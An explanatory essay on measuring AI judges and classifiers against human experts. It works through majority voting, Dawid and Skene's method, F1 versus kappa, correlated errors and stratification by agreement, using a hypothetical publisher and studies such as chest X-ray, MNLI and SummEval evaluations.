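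Dawid and Skene's method improves most on majority voting when some raters are very bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3 percent of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4 percent. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. In the simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026), a mix of strict and lenient raters also hurt majority voting more than it hurt Dawid and Skene's method.

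The method would not help the publisher. The three experts say yes equally often and agree with one another equally often, so it would weight them equally and return the majority vote. It would also estimate that each expert is right 85 percent of the time, even if half the summaries were toss-ups, because it assumes that every item has a true label.

### Mistakes that experts share

Majority voting cancels out experts' mistakes only when they make them on different items. Suppose the publisher's experts all trained in the same department, which taught them to accept a faulty statistical test, and 100 of the summaries rely on that test. The experts will all call those summaries sound. A system that correctly flags the problem will be marked wrong on all 100, and adding more experts from that department won't fix this.

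Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marked names in texts and tended to miss the same difficult ones. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI systems, continues to allow for the possibility, as new judgments come in, that raters may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Nine language models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from the other. The gold standard was the majority vote of 100 people. If *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

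effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Weighting the judges, including by Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11 percent of the gap on any dataset, even when the weights came from the correct answers. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true label is known, so when several judges make the same mistake, it counts their agreement as evidence that they are right.

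People shared fewer mistakes than the models did. Across three datasets, Kohli estimates that the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes and the models 2.2 to 2.5. Voting therefore helps a panel of people more than a panel of models. It can also raise a system's measured agreement with people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura and colleagues found that language models' agreement with human coders was 0.08 higher on Krippendorff's alpha when the reference was the coders' majority vote.

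## Can an F1 score be compared with a kappa?

The publisher's system has an F1 of 0.745 against the majority vote, and its experts have a kappa of 0.49 with one another. Anyone who puts these numbers side by side might conclude that the system is far better than the experts. But if you score one expert against another with F1, you also get 0.745. (It doesn't matter which of the two you treat as the gold standard. Swapping them turns precision into recall and recall into precision, and F1 stays the same.)

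F1 and kappa give different scores for guessing. Someone who answers without reading the summaries gets a kappa of about 0, but an F1 of 0.50 by tossing a coin or 0.67 by always saying yes. A system with an F1 of 0.49, the same number as the experts' kappa, would therefore score slightly worse than a coin toss.

Richie and colleagues explain that researchers usually use kappa for people and F1 for systems. Some then compare the two directly. *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* tested a program that reads medical reports for signs that a patient has had another cancer. It compared the program's F1 with the annotators' average kappa to decide whether the program did as well as a human.

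### When the two converge

In one situation this comparison is legitimate. Let *a* be the number of items to which two raters both say yes, *b* and *c* the numbers to which only the first or only the second says yes, and *d* the number to which both say no. Then:

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

F1 does not depend on *d*, and kappa approaches F1 as *d* grows. If we divide the top and bottom of the second formula by *d*, the top becomes 2*a* − 2*bc*/*d*, which approaches 2*a*. The bottom approaches (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *c*), or 2*a* + *b* + *c*, so kappa approaches 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1.

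Suppose the publisher keeps adding summaries that both experts consider sound:

| Total summaries | Both experts say no | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 745 | 0.745 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 8,745 | 0.745 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 98,745 | 0.745 | 0.74 |

Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, shows the same thing with another table, where F1 is 0.849 and kappa starts at 0.675. Increasing the number of joint noes from 192 to almost 40,000 raises kappa to 0.848.

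F1 can stand in for kappa on tasks such as marking phrases in a text, as Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) pointed out in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*. If the publisher asked its experts to underline the flawed passages instead of answering yes or no, they would all leave a huge number of passages unmarked. Nobody could count these passages because, as GATE's *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks* explains about marking names in text, it is unclear how many words an unmarked stretch should contain. Kappa can't be calculated without that count, but F1 can, and it is close to what kappa would be for any large count. *SynEL*, a test for programs that link names in dialogues to database entries, measures agreement among its three annotators with F1.

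Some papers explain the convergence of F1 and kappa by saying that chance agreement is close to zero. *Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature* says this about the pₑ in kappa's formula, but pₑ also counts chance agreement on what to leave unmarked, so it actually approaches 1. The chance of two people marking the same passage does approach zero. If each expert marked 1,000 of 100,000 passages at random, they would have only about 10 marks in common.

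When yes is a common answer, as it is for the publisher, you have to correct F1 for chance before comparing it with a kappa. If one rater says yes to a share *p*₁ of the items and the other to a share *p*₂, shuffling their answers would give an F1 of about:

F1 expected by chance = 2*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

*On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance* (Warrens, 2008) shows that correcting F1 for chance gives exactly Cohen's kappa. The correction subtracts the F1 expected by chance from the observed F1, then divides by 1 minus the chance F1. For the publisher's experts, the chance F1 is 0.5, so an F1 of 0.745 becomes a kappa of 0.49.

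A cruder correction can be very misleading. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* treats an F1 of 0.5 as the neutral point and proposes rescaling F1 to 2 × F1 − 1. That works for the publisher's first batch. In the second batch, where each expert flags 15 percent of the summaries, two experts share only 45 flags and have an F1 of 0.15. The rescaled figure is −0.70, which suggests that the experts strongly contradict each other, even though chance alone would give an F1 of 0.15.

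### What prevalence does to F1

Even two F1 scores aren't comparable if they come from batches with different prevalence. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, derive a formula for the F1 that an expert should expect against a majority label. Let *m* be the share of items that the majority labels yes, and suppose the expert matches the majority on any item with probability *p*. As shares of all items, she can expect *mp* correct flags, *m*(1 − *p*) misses and (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) false alarms. Putting these into F1 gives:

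expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

The table shows the results for an expert who matches the majority 90 percent of the time, along with two ways of guessing:

| | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Expert's kappa | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| F1 from tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| F1 from always saying yes | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

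The expert is equally good in every column. With 1,000 items and a prevalence of 1 percent, she catches 9 of the 10 positive cases but also flags 99 of the 990 others, so most of her flags are wrong. Both F1 and kappa depend on prevalence, so both fall, and the gap between them narrows as positive cases become rarer.

The formula assumes that the expert is as likely to err on a negative case as on a positive one. That is often too pessimistic for rare conditions, where most negative cases may be obvious. If she matched the majority on 99 percent of the negative cases instead of 90 percent, her F1 at a prevalence of 1 percent would be 0.62 rather than 0.15. The formula is therefore better for showing how much prevalence matters than for predicting a real expert's score.

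### Which class, and which average?

F1 also depends on which answer you call positive. In the publisher's second batch, two experts have an F1 of 0.15 for "serious flaw." If the publisher had asked whether each summary was sound, the same judgments would give an F1 of 0.85, because the experts agree that 1,445 summaries are sound. Kappa is 0 either way. The two F1 scores are closer when the classes are more even. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two obstetricians reading 20 fetal heart traces. Their F1 is 0.80 for "abnormal" and 0.88 for "normal," and their kappa is 0.69.

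Evaluators often combine the F1 scores for several classes into one. There are three common ways to do it:

- Macro F1 is the plain average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- Weighted F1 weights each class by how often it appears in the gold standard.
- Micro F1 adds up the correct labels, false alarms and misses for all classes, then calculates a single F1. If every item gets exactly one label, this is the same as accuracy, because each wrong label is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another.

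Suppose the publisher scores a useless system on the second batch, one that calls every summary sound. The gold standard is one expert's answers, and the table compares the system with a second expert:

| | Second expert | System that calls everything sound |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "serious flaw" | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| F1 for "no serious flaw" | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.745 | 0.78 |
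| Micro F1 | 0.745 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the publisher takes the experts' raw agreement of 74.5 percent as the ceiling, a system that never finds a flaw scores above it on weighted and micro F1 and far below it on macro F1. Using the same average for both the system and the expert doesn't solve the problem, since the system still scores higher than the expert on two of the three averages. The F1 for "serious flaw" shows that the system finds none, but many papers report only an average.

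*Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* reports macro F1 for accuracy and Fleiss' kappa for agreement. Only kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the two measures also weight categories differently. Macro F1 gives every category the same weight, while in a task with many categories Fleiss' kappa depends mostly on the common ones.

### F1-kappa

*Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 16,123 Reddit comments. The task was to identify which of five moral values, such as care or fairness, each comment expressed. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 0.55, while the human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36. A follow-up, *Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025), points out that these numbers can't be compared, so nobody could tell whether 0.55 was good.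 It proposes a measure called F1-kappa that puts people and systems on the same scale.

To calculate an F1 score for the experts, you take one annotator at a time and score her against the average of the others. If one of the publisher's other two experts flags a summary and the other doesn't, its gold value is 0.5. Her precision is the average gold value of the summaries she flags. Her recall is the total gold value of the summaries she flags, divided by the total for all summaries.

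Each of the publisher's experts flags 1,000 of the 2,000 summaries. Of the 1,000 that any one expert flags, each of the other two also flags 745, so those 1,000 summaries have a total gold value of 745. The total gold value of all 2,000 summaries is 1,000. Precision and recall are therefore both 745/1,000, or 0.745, and so is F1.

The next step is the correction for chance. An expert who flagged summaries at random would have a precision equal to the average gold value of all summaries, here 0.5, and a recall equal to the share she flags, also 0.5. Her F1 would be 0.5. The final formula has the same form as kappa:

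F1-kappa = (F1 − expected F1) / (1 − expected F1)

For the publisher this is (0.745 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.49. You then score the system the same way, with the same reduced panels, using its answers in place of the left-out expert's.

The result is the same as the experts' kappa because, with two raters, F1-kappa uses the chance correction that Warrens analyzed and so equals Cohen's kappa. This also explains why F1-kappa behaved much like Fleiss' kappa when Bulla and colleagues tested it on artificial data, with five simulated annotators labeling 500 items. The similarity held whether positive labels were rare or common, and also when annotations were missing. The main advantage of F1-kappa is with tasks like theirs, where a comment can express several values at once and not every annotator labels every comment.

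For an ordinary yes-or-no task, you could get much the same comparison by using kappa for both people and systems. *Automated Multitier Tagging of Chinese Online Health Education Resources* does this for an AI system that assigns topic tags to documents. Two non-expert raters had a kappa of 0.32 with each other, and the system had a kappa of 0.54 with the human tags. But the human figure comes from 100 documents and the system's from 1,000, so the human figure could be low partly because those 100 documents were harder.

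### Do models match humans on moral values?

On F1-kappa, GPT-4 scored higher than the human annotators for all five values:

| | GPT-4 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Purity | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Reported overall score | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Plain average of the five | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Bulla and colleagues conclude that modern language models match human performance on this task. Their comparison is much better than comparing 0.55 with 0.36, and GPT-4 scores higher than the humans whether the average is weighted or plain. But both scores must use the same kind of average. The reported overall score gives more weight to values that annotators chose more often, so comparing GPT-4's plain average of 0.39 with the humans' reported 0.43 would wrongly put GPT-4 behind. The paper gives no confidence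 intervals for these scores, so the gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 on care, fairness and authority could be noise.

The annotators were undergraduate research assistants with two months of training, not senior experts, according to *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which describes how the labels were made. The team picked the five best of 27 to do most of the work, partly because they agreed well with others. It also told them not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of agreement.

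A more serious problem is that F1 and kappa can both give a system a higher score for flagging doubtful cases. Suppose the publisher receives a third batch, with 1,800 summaries that are clearly sound and 200 toss-ups. Each expert flags 100 of the toss-ups, roughly at random, so two experts share about 50 flags and have an F1 of 0.50. A system that flags all 200 shares 100 flags with each expert and has an F1 of 0.67, yet it agrees with each expert on 95 percent of summaries, as often as the experts agree with each other. The system's kappa is also higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.47 for the experts, so correcting for chance doesn't remove the advantage.

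Language models do seem to flag moral values more readily than people do. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested three newer models on comments from the same Reddit collection. They criticize the earlier GPT-4 study for using a strict majority vote, which they say left out subtler moral content, and for ranking annotators by a leave-one-out method that they consider statistically weak. They instead estimated the correct labels with a version of Dawid and Skene's method, treating each model as one more annotator. (A model's answers therefore help determine the labels it is scored against, as each person's do.)

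Averaged over the five values, the typical annotator missed 50 percent of the comments that expressed a value and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 10 percent and wrongly flagged 18 percent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, was 86 percent for the model and 72 percent for the annotator.

Whether the model or the annotator has the higher F1 depends on how common a given value is. If one comment in five expressed it, those error rates would give the model an F1 of 0.69 and the annotator 0.58. If one in twenty did, the model would score 0.34 and the annotator 0.39. False alarms lower F1 more when the value is rarer, because there are more negative cases to get wrong.

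The models did worse at judging whether a comment had any moral content. On balanced accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked at the 57th percentile of annotators, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were both at the 14th. The Reddit collection had only six human coders, so those two models came last or next to last. A model that slightly over-predicts each of five values has five chances to label a neutral comment as moral.

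Some of the apparent false alarms may be moral content that people missed. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent specialist to review texts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the specialist sided with the models in most cases. But the review covered only texts with especially large disagreements, so it can't show how often the models' extra flags were right overall.

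## What does a score near expert agreement show?

The publisher's system matches the majority vote on 74.5 percent of the summaries, exactly as often as two of the experts agree with each other. Whether that is a good result depends on why the experts disagree.

Suppose each expert independently gets 15 percent of the summaries wrong. Their majority vote is then right 93.9 percent of the time. If the system is right with probability *s*, and its mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes, it matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

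0.939*s* + 0.061(1 − *s*) = 0.745

This gives *s* = 0.78. The system gets about 440 summaries wrong, while each expert gets 300 wrong. (If its mistakes are related to the experts', its accuracy could be anywhere from 68 to 81 percent, which is still below their 85.)

If experts are instead evenly split on about half the summaries, 74.5 percent is the highest score any system could get on average, so this one has made no avoidable mistakes.

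The same score therefore fits a system that makes almost 50 percent more mistakes than an expert and a system that makes none.

### Sorting results by expert agreement

The publisher can learn more without collecting any new votes. It can score the system separately on the 1,235 summaries where the experts were unanimous and the 765 where they split. The table shows how often the system should match the majority in each group, along with a fourth expert who didn't vote:

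| | A: experts slip | B: half are toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| System, unanimous votes | 78% | 90% |
| Fourth expert, unanimous votes | 85% | 90% |
| System, split votes | 70% | 50% |
| Fourth expert, split votes | 74.5% | 50% |

If the experts slip at random, a split vote doesn't mean the summary was hard, so the system does nearly as well on split votes as on unanimous ones. If half the summaries are toss-ups, every split vote is a toss-up and nobody can beat 50 percent on those. The figure for unanimous votes is 90 percent rather than 100 because a quarter of the toss-ups come out unanimous by luck. The three experts' votes alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the system's answers can, because they act as a fourth vote.

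Elangovan and colleagues recommend sorting results this way, and they tried it on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. Five radiologists had independently marked each image for 13 findings, and their majority vote was the gold standard. Three radiologists outside that vote had judged the same images, and the team ran the AI models Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on them.

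Here are the F1 scores for Gemini 3 and the average held-out radiologist on three of the findings:

| Finding | Reference vote | Images | Share positive | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 58% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 46% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| | All | 500 | 52% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 51% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
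| | 4–1 | 196 | 37% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| | All | 500 | 30% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | 4–1 | 125 | 54% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| | 5–0 | 269 | 53% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| | All | 500 | 53% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Support devices are things like tubes and pacemakers. Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored slightly above the radiologists on the most disputed images. On the unanimous images, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored 22 points below the radiologists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25 points below.

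The models' F1 scores on the disputed images overstate their performance. Their precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled all 50 images positive, GPT-5.1 labelled 49 and Gemini 3 labelled 48. Since 29 of the 50 were positive, labelling every image positive gives an F1 of 0.73. The radiologists matched the majority on 67 percent of these images and the models on 58 to 62 percent. The models did as well as the radiologists on F1 only because labelling everything positive produces a high F1.

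For enlarged hearts, the F1 gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists grows from 2 points on all images to 35 points on the unanimous ones. But only six of the 162 unanimous images were positive. Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms. Finding one more would have raised its F1 from 0.35 to 0.42. The rarity of positive images also exaggerates the gap. With the same error rates and equal numbers of positive and negative images, Gemini 3 would have an F1 of about 0.76 and the radiologists about 0.87. In accuracy, the radiologists' lead barely changed, from 6 points on all images to 7 on the unanimous ones.

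Lung opacity gives the cleanest test, because the share of positive images is almost the same at every level of agreement. The radiologists trailed GPT-5.1 by 3 points on 3–2 votes, then led it by 2 and 6 points as agreement rose. They trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 points, then led it by 11 and 17. Their lead over Gemini 3 was 6, 1 and 7 points, with no clear trend. Disputed images seem to hide some differences in skill, but the effect is smaller than the most striking examples suggest.

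Sorting images by agreement can also support a claim of parity. For fluid in the lungs, GPT-5.1 and the radiologists both had an overall F1 of 0.58. On the unanimous images, GPT-5.1 matched the majority 93 percent of the time, and the radiologists did so 94 percent of the time. GPT-5.1's F1 on those images was 7 points lower than the radiologists', but only 24 of the 308 images were positive.

Elangovan and colleagues also sorted about 200,000 mammograms from a German screening program, but this comparison is much weaker. Two doctors read each mammogram, and a third label settled disagreements. The team had no held-out doctor to compare with the AI, so it picked one of the reference labels at random as the "human" answer. When the two doctors agreed, that answer was bound to score 1.00. The reported gap of 89 points between human and AI on those mammograms therefore doesn't measure how well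 another doctor would have done.

### When the same people do the sorting

A similar problem arises whenever evaluators sort items by the experts' votes and then measure agreement among those same experts. By definition, the publisher's experts agree with one another 100 percent of the time on summaries with unanimous votes and 33 percent of the time on those with split votes.

If experts slip at random, a fourth expert who is as good as the other three will agree with each of them on about 85 percent of the unanimous summaries and 58 percent of the split ones. She will appear worse than her colleagues on easy cases and much better on hard ones, even though she is equally good on both.

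Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found this pattern in an AI model. They used about 10,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI, a collection in which five people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each pair 20 times, and the team took its most common answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha:

| Pairs of sentences | People with one another | Claude with the people's majority |
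|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four out of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

They conclude that Claude seems to match the human majority only because so many labels are noisy. They are right that it doesn't fully match the majority, since it gave a different answer on 11 percent of the unanimous pairs. But the human figure of 1.00 is no fairer a standard than the 0.04, because a sixth person would also have disagreed with some unanimous verdicts. On the X-rays, the held-out radiologists matched unanimous verdicts about 95 percent of the time.

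In a simulation from the same paper, two simulated people label each item and a third labeler answers at random. When the two people disagree often enough, the random labels appear to agree with them better than the two people agree with each other.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, designed two checks for this effect. The first needs at least six raters, three to decide which items count as disputed and three to provide the human scores. In the second, a human rater takes the AI judge's place, and the remaining raters decide which items are disputed. If that rater also seems to beat the others on disputed items, an AI judge's advantage on those items may mean nothing.

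They reanalyzed three collections of ratings from software engineering. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared better than people at judging whether the summary covered the right content, but a human scored in its place showed the same advantage. On disputed commit messages (programmers' notes about their changes), GPT-4 appeared better at judging how well a note explained the reason for a change, but its advantage shrank once they also scored people against the pooled ratings of the others. Across all items, the best AI judge from each original study scored below a held-out human.

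### Is an expert's expected score a cap?

In the X-ray paper, Elangovan and colleagues calculate an expected accuracy for each level of agreement. If three out of five experts say yes, they assume another expert will say yes with probability 0.6, so her expected accuracy is 60 percent. This estimate was close for people, as the held-out radiologists averaged 63 percent on images with a 3–2 split.

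But they also say to expect about 60 percent from machines, which doesn't follow, because a system can always give the more common answer. Suppose the publisher had five experts, each right 85 percent of the time, who made their mistakes at random. When they split 3–2, the majority would be right 85 percent of the time, so a perfect system would match it on 85 percent of those summaries and a sixth expert on 74.5 percent. If experts in general were evenly divided on all of those summaries, both would match the majority on 50 percent. A 3–2 vote is only a rough estimate of how experts in general would divide, and the true share on the majority's side could be well above or below 60 percent.

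One result in their own data is above the supposed limit. On 76 disputed images for fluid in the lungs, Gemini 3 matched the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the radiologists. (This is one of dozens of comparisons, so it may be luck.)

Richie and colleagues simulated a model that agreed with two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. In response, Elangovan and colleagues point out that if expected accuracy is 60 percent, a score on 100 items will fall between 50 and 70 percent about 97 percent of the time. A model could therefore score higher than the humans by chance.

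That is true of a single test, but Richie and colleagues ran theirs 100 times. The probability of such a large average difference arising by chance was less than 1 in 10²⁵. The reply therefore doesn't successfully defend the idea that agreement is a ceiling. It does support the narrower claim that a weak system can score as well as an expert on items where experts barely agree, as the models that answered yes to almost everything did.

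As a rule of thumb, Elangovan and colleagues advise sorting results whenever a score is below 80 percent. In support, they incorrectly calculate a 2 percent chance of scoring at least 80 percent on 30 yes-or-no items by guessing. That is the chance of scoring at least 70 percent, and the chance of scoring at least 80 percent is below 0.1 percent. A score above 80 percent can also be misleading, as the next example shows.

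### Two equal kappas

*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for programs that choose which AI model should answer a user's question. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each answer was correct. To check this judge, they had six PhD-level annotators mark 150 answers using the known correct answers. The annotators agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.835, and the judge agreed with their majority vote at a kappa of 0.835. Li and colleagues conclude that the judge "operates at human-level reliability."

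The two kappas aren't comparable, because the first is between individuals and the second is with a majority vote. The paper's appendix contains the figures for a fairer comparison:

| | Annotators with one another | Judge with individual annotators | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The first two columns are averages. The judge disagrees with a typical annotator about 50 percent more often than another annotator does. If the annotators' disagreements are slips, a held-out annotator should match a good majority vote about 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the judge. But with only 150 answers, the judge's true figure could be between about 87 and 95 percent, so the study doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a person either.

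The annotators also had an advantage over the judge because they were told to skip ambiguous cases. Each annotator labeled only 86 to 100 of the 150 answers, while the judge had to label all of them. Skipping may also explain why the annotators' Fleiss' kappa is lower than their average Cohen's kappa. The two are usually close when raters say yes at similar rates, but here they were probably calculated on different subsets of the answers. Li and colleagues could not have said that the judge matched the human figure if they had used 0.89.

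The judge also erred more often by rejecting answers than by accepting them. If "correct" is the positive class, its precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.89 imply that it rejected ten answers the majority accepted and accepted only two that the majority rejected. A benchmark that relies on this judge will therefore tend to underrate the models it tests.

### Mistakes no expert would make

The publisher's system contradicts the majority of the three experts on 510 summaries. It could be agreeing with the one dissenting expert every time, or contradicting all three experts every time. Its score is 74.5 percent either way, but few publishers would consider the two systems equally good.

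The X-ray study has a real example of the second kind. Gemini 3 reported a support device in about half of the 187 images where all five reference radiologists saw none. The held-out radiologists averaged one or two such false alarms. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses the term "non-human errors" for mistakes that people would rarely make, such as confidently calling a dog a cat. It cites face recognition research in which people erred mainly because of poor lighting or difficult angles, while models were more likely to mistake two different people for the same person.

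A model's mistakes can also be more repeatable than a person's. When Claude judged the MNLI sentences 20 times, its answers had an alpha of 0.96 with one another. Asking Claude again will usually produce the same mistake, whereas a second expert will often catch the first one's slip. Elangovan and colleagues point out in the MNLI paper that agreement measures were not designed to detect such consistent errors.

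Two raters with nearly the same accuracy can be wrong about different things. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with committees of three lay raters on 3,957 questions about AI safety, facts and reasoning. The committees were right 62.5 percent of the time and the model 65.3 percent. But on 12.7 percent of the questions only the committee was right, and on 15.5 percent only the model was. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78 percent of the time. Nobody has found a reliable way to choose between them, and the methods the team tried did slightly worse, on average, than relying on the better of the two.

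You can't tell how much two raters' mistakes overlap from a description of their weaknesses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of anchoring, or giving too much weight to first impressions. Doctors and language models both do this, but the order of information in the prompt may trigger a model's mistake, so the two may go wrong on different patients. On the other hand, a model trained on doctors' writing may have learned their bad habits. The paper recommends that hospitals test doctors and models on the same cases.

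### Severity

F1, kappa and accuracy all count a trivial mistake the same as a disastrous one. If the publisher's system misses 255 flawed summaries, its F1 is the same whether the flaws are missing caveats or invented results.

In medicine, some researchers measure the severity of errors separately. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. In most of these errors, the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases. For *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), radiologists rated the likely consequences of the wrong answers to 169 radiology questions and judged 72 percent of those answers moderately or highly severe. An expert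 and a system could therefore be equally accurate on these questions while one put patients in far more danger.

### Agreeing more but concluding something else

An AI judge can also match or exceed the agreement between experts while changing the overall conclusion. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians and two AI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, looked for mistakes in patients' care, some of it from clinicians who had help from an AI tool. On whether there was a mistake, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.260 between two physicians, while GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.283 with the physicians and o3 had 0.306.

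By this standard, both models were at least as good as another physician. But the physicians' ratings implied that the tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7 percent, while GPT-4.1's implied 21.5 percent and o3's 19.1 percent. The physicians may have understated the benefit, since random rating mistakes make the two groups of patients look more alike, or the models may have overstated it because their standards for good treatment resemble the tool's. The kappas can't show which explanation is right. Agreement this low also makes being as good as another physician a weak recommendation for a judge. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* states that no judge can be "validated against a reference that does not exist."

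### Chance

Sometimes two scores are close only because the sample is small. If the publisher had tested its system on 100 summaries and it had matched the majority on about 75, its true rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 82 percent. That range includes the 81 percent that a held-out expert would score if experts make mistakes at random, but also scores too low to count as expert.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behavior in AI systems, six people checked 30 responses each for violations. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and pairs of people who had checked the same responses agreed 88.9 percent of the time (0.76). The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. But the human figure comes from three pairs of people, who agreed in 80 of 90 comparisons. The true rate of agreement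 between people could be as low as 81 percent or as high as 94, so the judge could agree with people several points more or less often than they agree with each other. Finding no difference in a sample this small doesn't establish that the two rates are equal. Establishing that requires a test designed for that purpose.

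## Does agreement among experts mean that they are right?

The publisher knows how consistently its experts reproduce one another's labels (reliability), but not whether those labels pick out the summaries with serious flaws (validity). If it had told the experts to flag any summary containing the word "proves," they would have agreed on almost all 2,000 summaries, but their labels would have been nearly useless. A careful overall judgment is closer to what the labels are meant to measure, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that it varies more from reader to reader.

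Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy. If every summary has a right answer, the three experts are either all right or all wrong on each of the 1,235 unanimous votes, and one or two of them are right on each of the 765 split votes. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 87 percent. The low figure is implausible because of what we know about the experts' training, rather than because they agree. But training can also teach a whole panel the same mistake, as with the faulty statistical test.

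### One AI judge and two panels

SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of news articles, shows how much can depend on the choice of panel. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an AI judge score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. The table gives the correlations:

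| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge agrees fairly well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowd. A weakness in the judge can't explain the difference, because the experts' average predicts the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does. Narayanan also tested six sizes of the same model. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never rose above about 0.05.

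The crowdworkers also agreed well with one another, so they weren't answering at random. The reliability of their average was about 0.83, which gives a √*R* ceiling of about 0.91, within the experts' range of 0.85 to 0.98. An evaluator who checked only reliability would have found no problem with either panel.

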